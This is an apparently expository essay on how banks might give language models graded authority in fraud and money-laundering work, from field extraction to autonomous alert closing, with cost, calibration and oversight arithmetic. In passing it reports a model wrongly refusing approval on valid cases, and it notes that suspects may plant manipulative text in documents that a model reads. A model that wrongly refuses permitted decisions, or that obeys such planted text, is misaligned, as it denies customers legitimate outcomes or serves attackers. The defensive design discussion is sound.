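A bank could use a language model in five ways, listed from least to most authority: to copy information from documents into fixed fields, to write rules that software tests and runs, to gather evidence from which a fixed policy determines the outcome, to recommend an outcome to a person, or to close cases on its own.

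### Reading documents into fixed fields

Suppose the family with the €40,000 deposit sends the bank a sales contract for the car collection. A language model reads it and fills in the buyer, the date and the price, and ordinary software does everything else.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, describes how to check such a reading. The model must copy a passage from the document to support each value. Software checks that the passage occurs there word for word, and a rule accepts only statements that this type of document can support. A sales contract can state a price, for example, but it can't establish that the seller is honest.

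This arrangement is most useful when a question covers many documents. In a test on 100 agreements, a model working alone at a low reasoning setting was asked for six complete lists and got none exactly right. When the model only extracted facts, and rules then compiled the lists, the system answered all ten test questions correctly. Extraction cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so extraction would pay for itself after about 36 questions if running the rules cost nothing.

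The check can also reject correct readings. One small open model, with 8 billion parameters, copied passages so poorly that its score fell from 60% to 45% when software enforced the quotation rule. A wrong reading can pass if the contract mentions both an asking price of €55,000 and an agreed price of €40,000, and the model accurately quotes the wrong one. The check also can't show that the contract is genuine.

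Suspects write some of the evidence and may try to manipulate a model that reads it, so the step that reads documents should not be permitted to take actions. In Handschuh and colleagues' design, software stores whatever the model writes as data and never executes it without checking it first.

### Writing rules that software tests and runs

A language model can also write a rule that software then applies to every case. The bank can read the rule, test it on past cases and switch it off, and the same case always gets the same answer. The model doesn't decide individual cases, but one bad rule can affect millions of payments.

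In *Patching the Blind Spots*, a study from eBay, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on real fraud. They used language models to improve a fraud detector without altering it. The detector combined gradient-boosted trees with a random forest and gave each transaction a score from 0 to 1,000.

The team had two reasons not to retrain the detector. Other decisions in the company depend on a deployed detector's scores, so replacing it is disruptive. The training data also covered only transactions that earlier filters had approved, so it had few examples of the kinds of fraud those filters usually stop. The company avoids this selective labels problem in testing by using a small group of transactions that it approves regardless of score.

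**Proposing rules.** The language models received a summary of the detector's trees and a table of SHAP values, but not the detector itself. The table showed which fields raised the scores of known frauds and which "neglected" fields contributed little or lowered them. For the neglected fields, it also showed how the fraud rate changed with the field's value. The models were told to propose patterns of fraud that the detector would miss, and to start each rule from a neglected field. Three open-weight models, all small enough to run on one workstation, ran ten times each and were told to write 50 rules per run.

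One rule picked out buyers in certain segments with an unusual number of failed payments to the same address in 14 days. The model reasoned that someone might be testing stolen cards. Fraud was only 1.09 times as common as average among failed payments to one address, but 71.6 times as common among the 6,249 transactions that matched the whole rule.

Software dropped any rule it couldn't execute, including the 44% of rules from a version of DeepSeek-R1 that used fields that didn't exist. It also dropped duplicates and rules whose matches were no more likely than average to be fraudulent. To count at a particular cut-off, a rule had to match at least three transactions scoring above that cut-off, and those matches had to be fraudulent more often than the other transactions above it.

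**Weighting them.** Each surviving rule received a weight called its lift. If 30% of the transactions above the cut-off are fraudulent but 60% of those that match the rule are, the lift is 2. (The team compared transactions with similar scores, so that a rule got no credit for what the detector already knew.) If a transaction scores higher than a share $p$ of past transactions, the rules that match it change $p$ to $p^*$:

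$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{lift}_1\times\text{lift}_2\times\cdots$$

A transaction that outranks 99% of the others has odds of 99 to 1. One matching rule with a lift of 2 doubles the odds to 198 to 1, so the transaction is treated as if it outranked 99.5%. The team averaged these adjustments over all the runs that produced usable rules and converted the result back to the detector's scale, so the old cut-off still worked. Switching the rules off restores the old scores.

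The table shows changes from the original detector in percentage points. Recall at equal precision measures how much more fraud the system catches when the same share of its alerts is correct. The public benchmark has seven test sets of bank account applications.

| Change to the detector | eBay: recall at equal precision | eBay: precision at equal recall | Benchmark: recall at equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
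| Rules from DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | −0.28 | −0.15 | −0.12 to +0.37 |
| Rules from Gemma 4 31B | +2.27 | +1.56 | −0.51 to +0.20 |
| Rules from Qwen3.5-35B | +3.88 | +3.09 | −0.36 to +0.19 |
| Rules from all three, averaged | +2.26 | +1.60 | −0.13 to +0.27 |
| One small further round of training | −7.69 | −2.85 | Not tested |
| Full retraining | −46.39 | −41.73 | −0.75 to +0.09 |

In the invented bank with 1,000 frauds, a gain of 2.26 points would catch about 23 more. This gain is modest, but full retraining seriously harmed the detector, which never reached its old precision at any cut-off. Qu and colleagues blame the biased training data. They did not try methods that correct for such bias, so a more careful retraining might have done better.

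The DeepSeek model did best on all seven benchmark tests but worst on eBay's data, though it produced the rules with the highest lifts there, including the one about failed payments. The model that did best on eBay's data was among the worst on the benchmark. Nothing in the earlier data showed which model would do well. Averaging all three models gave a worse result than the best model alone but avoided the bad results.

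The rules were useful only as small, carefully weighted corrections. When the team scored transactions by the share of rules each one matched, recall was almost 36 points lower than the original detector's at the same precision.

The team also replayed the method on a detector that eBay had used in production, with one of the three language models replaced. It set the weights on data from February 2026 and kept them fixed for seven months. Precision at equal recall was higher every month, by 5.64 points overall, and the gain was statistically clear in five of the seven months. At lower cut-offs, the adjusted detector did slightly worse than the original.

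All of this happened offline, on past transactions. eBay has not deployed the rules, so nobody knows how quickly fraudsters would adapt to them. Qu and colleagues also did not compare the language models with ordinary software that searches data for rules, which might have done as well. They call this missing comparison the main gap in their study.

### Rules from the text of a law

eBay's rules came from data, but a bank also has to turn laws and policies into rules. Handschuh and colleagues gave a model the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" and tested its drafts on six cases it couldn't see. All five runs ended with a rule that passed every case, three of them at the first attempt. Clear error messages helped. When the message said only that the software expected a semicolon, the model repaired 5 of 10 faulty drafts at the first request. When it explained where the semicolon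 belonged, the model repaired all ten.

A vaguer law proved much harder. The Dutch criminal code defines fraud partly by "cunning tricks" and "a web of fabrications". Scheffers, in *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, asked five researchers in AI and law to write rules for classifying reports of online fraud. Three worked without a language model. The other two could use one and chose ChatGPT.

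ChatGPT did not give the pair a usable set of rules for applying the law. The rules it wrote from the legal text were too general to apply to the examples, which were posts from a consumer forum. The rules it wrote from the posts were too specific to fit other cases. The pair eventually went back to the legal text and worked out the rules themselves. But they said ChatGPT had helped them start faster, partly because its mistakes taught them about the task.

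Both groups still got the law wrong. The group of two treated deception as one way for a benefit to be unlawful, when the law makes it a separate requirement. The other group kept the requirements separate, but one of its rules implied that a buyer who had received something had not been defrauded, even if the seller had posted a box of stones.

The study is too small to show what language models can do in general. None of the five was an expert in fraud or criminal law, they had only 75 minutes for a deliberately difficult task, and the pair used one chatbot in December 2025. Still, it makes a useful comparison with eBay, where Qu and colleagues could test hundreds of rules on labelled transactions and discard the bad ones. The pair had one or two posts for each kind of fraud. Anyone can write test cases for the 500-franc sentence because its meaning is settled, but people would first have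 to agree on the test cases for "cunning tricks", which has what Hart called open texture.

Good test cases may make longer laws manageable. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe a system in which language models write eligibility rules and ordinary software applies them. Their company, Aethis, is deploying it in a UK immigration pilot where solicitors make the decisions. Nested exceptions are the difficult part of such rules. For example, a customer might need a receipt unless the sum is under €500, but still need one if they split a larger sum to get below the limit.

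In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 cases correctly when it applied an invented spacecraft regulation directly. It wrongly refused approval in the other seven, and got all seven wrong again in each of ten further runs. A prompt that warned about exceptions cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrongful approvals. By April, most of the original errors had disappeared, although the provider had not changed the model's name.

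This instability is a good reason to have software apply the rules. A bank that tests a model in March may be using a different one in April, while a stored rule changes only when someone edits it. Simpson and colleagues' software gave the expected answer in all 225 of their own test cases, which shows that it applies its rules exactly, but not that the rules state the law correctly. A better test of the rules used 949 cases from an outside collection of legal tasks, where the software was more accurate than each of three leading models of the time.

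### Gathering evidence while a fixed policy decides

When a cardholder doesn't answer a message about a €600 purchase from an online electronics shop, the bank could let an agent investigate but leave the decision to written rules. Suppose its policy asks for four facts:

- whether the cardholder has used this device before
- whether earlier orders went to this delivery address
- how many other customers' alerts involve the address
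- anything else that could explain the purchase or cast doubt on it

The policy closes the alert if the device and address are both familiar and no other customer's alert involves the address. It blocks the card if both are new. All other cases go to a person, as does any case with an entry under "anything else".

The agent queries the order history and finds that the device and the address are both new. No other alerts involve the address. The policy would block the card based on these facts. But the agent also searches the call records and finds a note from two days earlier that the cardholder phoned to report a move to this address. It enters the note under "anything else", and software confirms that the note exists. The case goes to a person, who has to decide whether the caller was really the cardholder, because a thief who had taken over the account might also have changed the address.

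The arrangement makes good use of the agent's ability to find facts nobody had listed, like Professor Glotz's broken leg. The agent can't block a card or close an alert itself. The bank can explain exactly how the facts led to the outcome, and can change the policy without retesting the agent's searches.

However, if the agent had stopped before reading the call records, the policy would have blocked an honest customer's card, even though it was applied exactly as written. The selection of evidence therefore greatly affects the decision. In the cryptocurrency cases of *AMLBench*, the agent left out many relevant transfers that it had seen, so a policy that received only the agent's list could not have taken them into account. A bank can reduce this risk by listing the sources that an agent must search before the policy runs, and letting the agent add others.

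The bank also has to keep judgements out of the evidence. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) presents an agent that searches the web for news about a customer and turns what it finds into a risk score. If a policy blocked every customer who scored above 70, the agent would effectively be making the decision. The bank would keep more control if the agent returned the articles and specific facts, such as whether a court had convicted the customer.

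### Recommending an outcome to a person

An agent can also suggest what to do, while a person makes the decision. Torres and colleagues' system does this for money laundering alerts, with a verifier and counterfactual checks on the model's reasons. Commercial products are similar. A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI* describes an agent that assembles evidence, compares it with known laundering patterns and brings riskier cases to investigators. The banks BMO and Amalgamated Bank are among the first to work with it.

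An agent can base its recommendation on everything in the file, including facts that no policy mentions, and the person can reject it. This arrangement fails if the person approves whatever the agent recommends, because the agent is then making the decisions that the person appears to make.

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses two agents from the software company Nasdaq Verafin. One handles sanctions alerts, and the other helps with enhanced due diligence, the closer checks banks make on riskier customers. Both make recommendations to staff. In Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, the bank's compliance officer, David Dawson, says investigators used to gather information by hand from several systems, so they began their cases with different facts.

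The published results come from the bank and its suppliers. According to Nasdaq Verafin's case study, the agents halved the time spent on both kinds of work. Crosman reports that the bank makes the same claim about research on fraud, sanctions and money laundering alerts, so it's unclear which work the figure covers. FNBO also uses a separate tool for fraud cases. Pindrop's *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO's Fraud Case Investigation* claims this tool makes investigations 35% to 40% faster and saves 11 to 13 minutes per case. These figures imply a case used to take about half an hour, three times the ten minutes assumed in the earlier example.

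The time saved doesn't show whether the agents decide correctly. Dawson makes one claim about quality in Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce*, that in the bank's own quality checks, the agents identified 100% of the cases that needed further review. This figure measures recall but not precision, so an agent that flagged every case would also score 100%. It also depends on how the bank decided which cases needed review. If it used its analysts' judgement, the figure measures agreement with them. FNBO's experience is good evidence that a bank can fit agents into its daily work, but little evidence about whether they make better decisions.

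### Closing cases alone

In June 2026, Nasdaq Verafin (2026) announced that its agents would soon be able to close false alarms themselves and pass on only the alerts that need a closer look. Each bank would choose how much people review. The company says that more than 650 institutions use its agents, but that figure doesn't show how many let them close alerts.

Agents that close alerts can free a lot of staff time. Suppose an agent handles the 5,795 alerts in the earlier example and closes 80% of the 4,995 false alarms, but also 2% of the 800 frauds. It would close 4,012 alerts, including 16 frauds. Staff could then spend the same 966 hours on the remaining 1,783 alerts, or more than half an hour on each instead of ten minutes.

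Whether the bank would catch more fraud with the agent depends on how much the extra review time helps. If people miss 10% of frauds in ten-minute reviews and 5% in half-hour reviews, the bank would miss 80 frauds without the agent and about 55 with it. If the rates are 5% and 4%, it would miss 40 without the agent and about 47 with it. Banks seldom know these rates, especially for money laundering cases.

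The vendor expects banks to automate decisions gradually. Taylor (2026) writes in *From Automation to Intelligence*, on the vendor's blog, that most banks begin with recommendations from the agent, and that many later find letting it decide lower-risk cases no different from tuning a traditional monitoring system. The comparison is only partly right, because a bank that raises a classifier's threshold can calculate exactly which past alerts would disappear. If the bank reruns an agent on past alerts, the agent may close different ones on another run or after an update.

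An agent with this authority can make the bank's response more lenient but never harsher, which protects customers from wrongful blocks. Handschuh and colleagues describe the opposite design, in which software applies the strictest verdict from several checks, so a model can raise an alarm but can't cancel one. This design protects better against missed crime, but the false alarms from every check add up. In a bank where 4,995 of 5,795 alerts are already false, the extra false alarms would add to the workload that led the bank to consider agents.

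### The case for giving an agent the whole task

People who favour giving an agent the whole task object to most of these arrangements. They argue that dividing an investigation into fixed steps discards context, limits what better models can do and moves errors to the handovers between steps.

Suppose the family with the car collection submits contracts from three buyers, and all three contain the same unusual spelling mistake. A model that reads each contract separately and extracts only the name, date and price would pass on nine correct values but lose the context that makes the mistake the best clue in the file. An agent that reads all three together might notice it. Designers could add a field for spelling, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

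Engineers who write fixed steps also have to keep adding to them. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a team that built an agent to propose improvements to recommendation systems. At first, engineers prescribed what the agent would read, check and repair, but they often had to add another branch of code for new kinds of material. The team then let the agent choose its own evidence and revise its own proposals. *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) argues more generally that fixed workflows suit only standardised tasks whose possible paths people can list in full. Few money laundering investigations are tasks of that kind.

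Fixed steps may also help less as models improve. The five prescribed roles in Microsoft's diagnostic system, for example, cut costs but added little accuracy. Handschuh and colleagues, who advocate combining models with rules, found that a model alone did as well as the combination on an easy review of five documents. It made the right decision in all 12 runs, for less than half the cost and in a third of the time.

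Hand-offs are also a weakness. In *Lost in Delegation*, the delegating agent received only the searchers' final reports and did worse than a single agent. A policy given only four facts about a €600 purchase is similarly limited.

There are also good arguments for fixed workflows. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026), on assigning customs codes to goods, notes that when the stages of a task are known in advance, fixing them makes results less variable, faults easier to find and costs easier to control. The survey *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) lists similar advantages, but describes agents that direct their own work as better at adapting as evidence comes in. Long procedures also remain a problem for some models working alone. In Handschuh and colleagues' simulated interviews, a model that applied the rules itself did about as well as the combined system for up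 to 48 questions. With 96 questions, it decided only 31 of 60 cases correctly, while the combined system made no mistakes.

Most companies had chosen fixed steps by late 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found them in 16 of 20 case studies, and 68% of the deployed agents in its survey took fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene. These figures show what developers were willing to risk with the models of the time, but they don't establish that fixed steps gave better results, and models have improved a great deal since.

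The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because software can limit an agent's powers without fixing its path. When the AgentX team let its agent choose its own path, software still controlled permissions, budgets, output checks and delivery, and the same independent auditor reviewed the proposals. This freedom created new problems because the agent could keep reading without committing to a proposal, or restart a broad investigation after a minor comment. In response, the team made it submit a complete proposal first and then fix only what prevented approval.

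A bank could do the same with a money-laundering case by letting an agent read the whole file and choose every query, while software prevented the agent from closing the case, blocking the account or contacting the customer. To find out whether fixed steps help, the bank could run this design and one with fixed steps on the same past cases, then have experienced investigators compare the results without knowing which design produced them. It would have to repeat the comparison when it changed models, since steps that made up for one model's weaknesses may only hinder the next.

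## Which cases should go to a person, and what review adds

The bank has to choose which cases its staff will review, whether an agent closes alerts or only recommends an outcome. It can choose them by comparing the cost of a review with the cost of the mistakes a review might prevent. The result is a referral band, the range of estimated fraud probabilities for which the bank sends a case to a person.

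### What each choice costs

Suppose the bank is holding a payment and can release it, block it or have someone review it. Blocking a legitimate payment costs €400, releasing a fraudulent one costs €1,600, and a review costs €25. If $p$ is the probability of fraud, releasing the payment costs $1600p$ on average and blocking it costs $400(1-p)$. These costs are equal at $p=0.2$, so a bank with no reviewers should block above that point and release below it.

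A reviewer who never makes a mistake costs €25 whatever the probability. Review is then cheaper than release when

$$25<1600p,\quad\text{so}\quad p>\frac{25}{1600}\approx0.016$$

and cheaper than blocking when

$$25<400(1-p),\quad\text{so}\quad p<1-\frac{25}{400}\approx0.94$$

Now suppose the reviewer wrongly releases 10% of frauds and wrongly blocks 10% of genuine payments. The cost of a review becomes

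$$25+0.1\times1600p+0.1\times400(1-p)=65+120p$$

This equals the cost of release at $p=65/1480\approx0.044$ and the cost of blocking at $p=335/520\approx0.64$, so the band shrinks at both ends. The table gives the average cost of each choice in euros.

| Probability of fraud | Release | Block | Review, no mistakes | Review, 10% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16 | 396 | 25 | 66 |
| 0.03 | 48 | 388 | 25 | 69 |
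| 0.20 | 320 | 320 | 25 | 89 |
| 0.50 | 800 | 200 | 25 | 125 |
| 0.80 | 1,280 | 80 | 25 | 161 |
| 0.97 | 1,552 | 12 | 25 | 181 |

At 0.03 and 0.80, a perfect reviewer is worth the money, but a fallible one makes things worse. If the reviewer got more than about 46% of cases wrong, no payment would be worth reviewing.

In the earlier example, 13.8% of the bank's 5,795 alerts were frauds. If the bank knew nothing more about the alerts, it should review them all. An agent is useful if it can separate them further. The agent in the last section closed 4,012 alerts, of which 16, or 0.4%, were frauds. Those frauds would cost the bank €25,600, while reviewing all 4,012 alerts would cost €100,300, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. At these prices, the bank should let the agent close them.

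### When the probabilities are wrong

Gabani points out that a decision threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities it is applied to. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 payments a 1% chance of fraud, but 10% of them are fraudulent. The bank releases them all and loses €160,000 on 100 frauds. Sending them all to the fallible reviewer would have cost €77,000.

Small errors matter more at the lower end of the band, because payments at 1% and 5% belong on opposite sides of it. A model that reports its confidence only in round figures, or as "fairly sure", can't separate them.

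Probabilities can also be right in a test and wrong in use. If a model is well calibrated on a sample that is half fraud, like the ones Shuster and colleagues used, a payment it scores at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being fraud. Among the bank's alerts, there are only 800 frauds to 4,995 genuine payments, so the same evidence gives odds of

$$9\times\frac{800}{4995}\approx1.44$$

or a probability of 0.59. With the fallible reviewer, the bank would block at 0.9 but should refer at 0.59.

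Engineers can often correct such errors afterwards. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method, which compares a model's stated confidence with its results on a separate set of cases and adjusts later confidence figures to match. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that passes doubtful cases to a person. It notes that models' stated confidence tends to be too high, so the assistant relies instead on the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer.

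A correction that works on average can still fail for some groups. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical models, cites evidence that letting a model abstain can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when its overall calibration looks good. At a bank, the equivalent group might be recent arrivals to the country with short account histories. If the model puts them at 0.7 when the true figure is 0.3, the bank blocks their payments without a review. If it is unsure about all of them, their payments wait in a queue while other customers' go through. The bank needs to check calibration separately for such groups.

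### Harms without an agreed price

The €400 for a wrongful block is an average, and much of the harm may never appear in the bank's accounts. A customer who can't access their money on the day rent is due could lose far more.

One way to deal with this is to repeat the calculation with other prices. If a wrongful block costs €10,000, a bank with a perfect reviewer should block without review only when the probability of fraud is above 0.9975. With the fallible reviewer, the bank should send cases to review when the probability is between 0.42 and 0.98. The lower limit rises from 0.044 to 0.42 because the reviewer wrongly blocks one innocent customer in ten. When a wrongful block is this harmful, review is too risky unless fraud is fairly likely.

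If the decision stays the same across the whole range of plausible costs for a wrongful block, nobody has to agree on a single figure. If the decision changes within that range, the bank can instead adopt a rule, such as never closing an account without a person's decision, however likely fraud seems. Such a rule still implies a cost. A bank that insists on reviewing cases it believes are 99% likely to be fraud is acting as if a wrongful block cost at least €2,500, even if its reviewers never make mistakes.

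At a probability of 0.8, one blocked customer in five is innocent, and the cheapest policy with a fallible reviewer is to block them all without review. Some people would accept every figure in the table and still reject the calculation altogether, because they think each of those customers is owed a hearing. Assigning a higher cost to wrongful blocks would not fully capture this objection, which concerns how the bank treats people as well as how often it is wrong.

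### Whether models know when they don't know

Answering only when confident is called selective prediction. The system sets a threshold $\tau$, answers when its confidence is at least $\tau$, and otherwise passes the case on. *Provable Limits* scores such a system on two measures:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{cases answered}}{\text{all cases}},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{cases answered}}$$

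An agent that decided 4,000 of the 5,795 alerts and got 80 of them wrong would have a coverage of 69% and a risk of 2%. A higher confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers risk if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong, but the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests barely showed this tendency.

The usual form of selective prediction also differs from the referral band because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. It would send a payment at 0.5 to a person first, because the model's verdict is least certain there. But with the fallible reviewer, a review at 0.5 saves €75, compared with €231 at 0.2.

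The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how well models decline to answer. Its benchmark, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. This rate measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

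Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in late October 2026 at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the November rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The table shows what these rates imply for 1,000 questions, counting partly correct answers as declined. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 was calculated from its published overall score.

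| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 174 | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives 73 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, and 127 more wrong ones. If declining to answer does no harm, Claude Opus 5.5 is the better choice only where the benefit of a right answer is at least 1.7 times the harm of a wrong one. That may be true for a model that suggests where an investigator could look next, but it seems unlikely for one that closes alerts.

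A model that declines more often may hallucinate less, but it leaves more cases for people to handle. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave the same number of acceptable answers, but Llama declined more often and hallucinated on 30% of questions, compared with 59% for Gemma. Some other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of all questions. An agent that declined half of the bank's alerts would leave its staff with about 480 hours of work.

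The AA-Omniscience figures also depend on the choice of questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for the model on an older set, and the rate fell to 4% after the firm removed questions that had become too easy. More importantly, the benchmark tests a model's recall without lookup. An agent that answers "I don't know" when asked for a date in company law may still assign far too high a probability to a family's story about a car collection.

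Evidence on judgement tasks is thinner. The medical studies that *OmniMed-Jev* cites found that models rarely abstain when it matters clinically, and that how often they abstain has little to do with how accurate they are. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging about the method. In its test, a small model judged medical evidence on 1,218 prompts and passed its least confident answers to a larger model. A rule trained to choose which answers to pass on did no detectably better than the small model's own probabilities, so a bank may not need to train a rule for choosing cases. But the rule had few useful cases to learn from, and the answers went to another model rather than a person.

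### How many checked cases a claim needs

If the bank can't rely on an agent's confidence, it can still measure how often the agent is wrong. Suppose it checks $n$ randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this happening with 300 decisions would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.049$$

If the error rate were 1% or more, the bank would see 300 cases without an error less than 5% of the time, which is the usual standard for ruling a rate out. A run of $n$ cases without an error supports an error rate below about $3/n$. To support a rate below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 cases without an error, which would take 500 hours to review at ten minutes each. A single error raises the number of cases needed to support a rate below 1% from 300 to about 475.

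A good agent can fail this test. The agent that closed 4,012 alerts was wrong about 0.4% of them. The chance of finding no frauds among 300 of its closures is $0.996^{300}\approx0.30$, so it would fail about seven times out of ten even though its error rate is well under 1%. The bank should plan for a larger sample that allows a few errors.

The bank also has to decide whether to measure the agent's errors as a share of frauds or of all alerts. An agent that closes 2% of frauds may be acceptable, and one that closes 20% is probably not, but across all 5,795 alerts the difference is between 16 errors and 160. To show that the agent closes fewer than 2% of frauds, the bank needs to test it on about 150 known frauds, and the agent has to keep all of them open. The bank would have to check about 1,090 random alerts to find that many frauds.

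The arithmetic assumes that future cases will resemble the ones checked and that the checker knows the right answer. Fraudsters look for whatever the agent misses, so future fraud cases may not resemble the checked ones. In laundering cases, the checker may not know the right answer, so finding no errors in 3,000 cases may show only that two people agreed on each one.

### Why an update restarts the count

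When the bank replaces the model, the 3,000 cases it checked with the old model no longer show that the error rate is below 0.1%, even if the new model does better on most tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for the previous model (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more capable overall but guessed more often. GPT-6.2 Sol also improved overall, but its score fell 14 points on one test of questions about software because it left out key facts more often than its predecessor. An investigator relying on an agent's summary would have trouble noticing such omissions.

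New versions also arrive faster than a bank can check thousands of cases by hand. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) notes that Google released four models in seven weeks. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days. If a bank adopted all four Google models and spent 500 hours checking each, it would need 2,000 hours.

The bank can save most of that time by reusing the same 3,000 cases, because finding the right answers takes far longer than running the agent again. It can run the new model on them and look closely at those where its verdict differs from the old model's. The set gets less useful with time, because fraud changes and engineers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes may fit it to those particular cases. The bank can also keep the old model for as long as the provider offers it. But Simpson and colleagues saw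 a model's answers change within a month while its name stayed the same, so a bank should rerun some of the cases regularly even when nobody has announced an update.

### How people use a model's advice

The referral band relies on the reviewer making up their own mind. If the agent recommends a verdict first, the reviewer may simply accept it.

Suppose an agent is right on 900 of 1,000 alerts. A reviewer who sees its recommendations rejects 30 of the 100 wrong ones and 18 of the right ones, so errors fall from 100 to 88. The bank has spent €25,000 to avoid 12 errors, or about €2,080 each, which is more than a missed fraud costs. A reviewer who rejected 80 of the wrong recommendations and the same 18 right ones would avoid 62 errors at about €400 each.

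Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by blocking a card because the agent recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, for example by overlooking a note in call records that the agent never opened.

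The cleanest way to measure errors of commission is to have people judge a case, show them the machine's advice, ask them again, and count how often wrong advice led them to abandon a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias among pathologists, takes this approach from a 2012 review. It also describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed, so a bank can't assume that giving reviewers more time would solve the problem.

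Studies disagree about how strong automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and asked them for judgements in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result.

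According to the survey, the results were poor because online workers earn more by finishing quickly and gain nothing by checking carefully. A bank's investigators may do better because they are experts doing their own work, but a bank that judges them by how many alerts they close gives them much the same incentive.

Language models may make matters worse because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) observes. In medicine, *OmniMed-Jev* cites 2026 work by Qazi and colleagues in which biased or overconfident output made clinicians less accurate, even after training in how to use AI. It also cites several other studies in which people kept relying on wrong advice. None of this work is about fraud investigators.

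In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that these policies rely on people to do this well, though the evidence suggests they can't. People struggle to tell good advice from bad, and they often make outcomes worse when they override an algorithm. More seriously, Green argues that such policies give false security. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will be watching it, then blame that person when the algorithm goes wrong.

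Before an agency could adopt an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public would then review its case. His evidence is a good reason not to assume that review helps, but it doesn't show that review can't be made to help. It also comes mostly from people advised by scores and predictions, before language models could lay out the evidence on a case. Such explanations could make advice easier to check, or they could make bad advice more persuasive.

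### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast cancer screening provides the kind of evidence Green asks for. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, reports the results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent each mammogram to either one or two radiologists and helped them detect suspicious findings.

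Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, and radiologists had less reading to do with AI. The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would appear between screenings with AI, which would suggest that it had missed them. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could easily be chance, but the trial showed that the rate with AI was at most 18% higher, within the 20% limit set in advance.

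Some of the extra cancers found with AI may have been growing too slowly to cause trouble within two years. Going by the published rates, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while cancers diagnosed between screenings fell only from about 93 without AI to 82 with it. Still, the trial compared complete ways of working on a large scale and showed that the one with AI was at least as good, with less work.

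Money-laundering work lacks several features that helped the AI in mammogram screening. The AI had one narrow task and many labelled images to learn from, and the researchers learned about missed cancers within two years. A radiologist also looked at every mammogram, so the AI only changed how much human attention each woman received.

A bank could copy that last feature by using a score to choose between one reviewer and two. With double review, two people decide separately and a third settles any disagreement. If each is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the others, the final verdict is wrong in 2.8%, and the arrangement costs about €55 a case. Including the cost of mistakes, the average is about $66+34p$, compared with $65+120p$ for a single reviewer. At these prices, double review is cheaper almost everywhere in the band. The advantage shrinks if the reviewers tend to make the same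 mistakes, and it probably disappears if both start from the same agent's recommendation. A bank can also copy the trial itself, by randomly assigning card alerts to reviewers with and without the agent and waiting for cardholders' replies.

### Making review real

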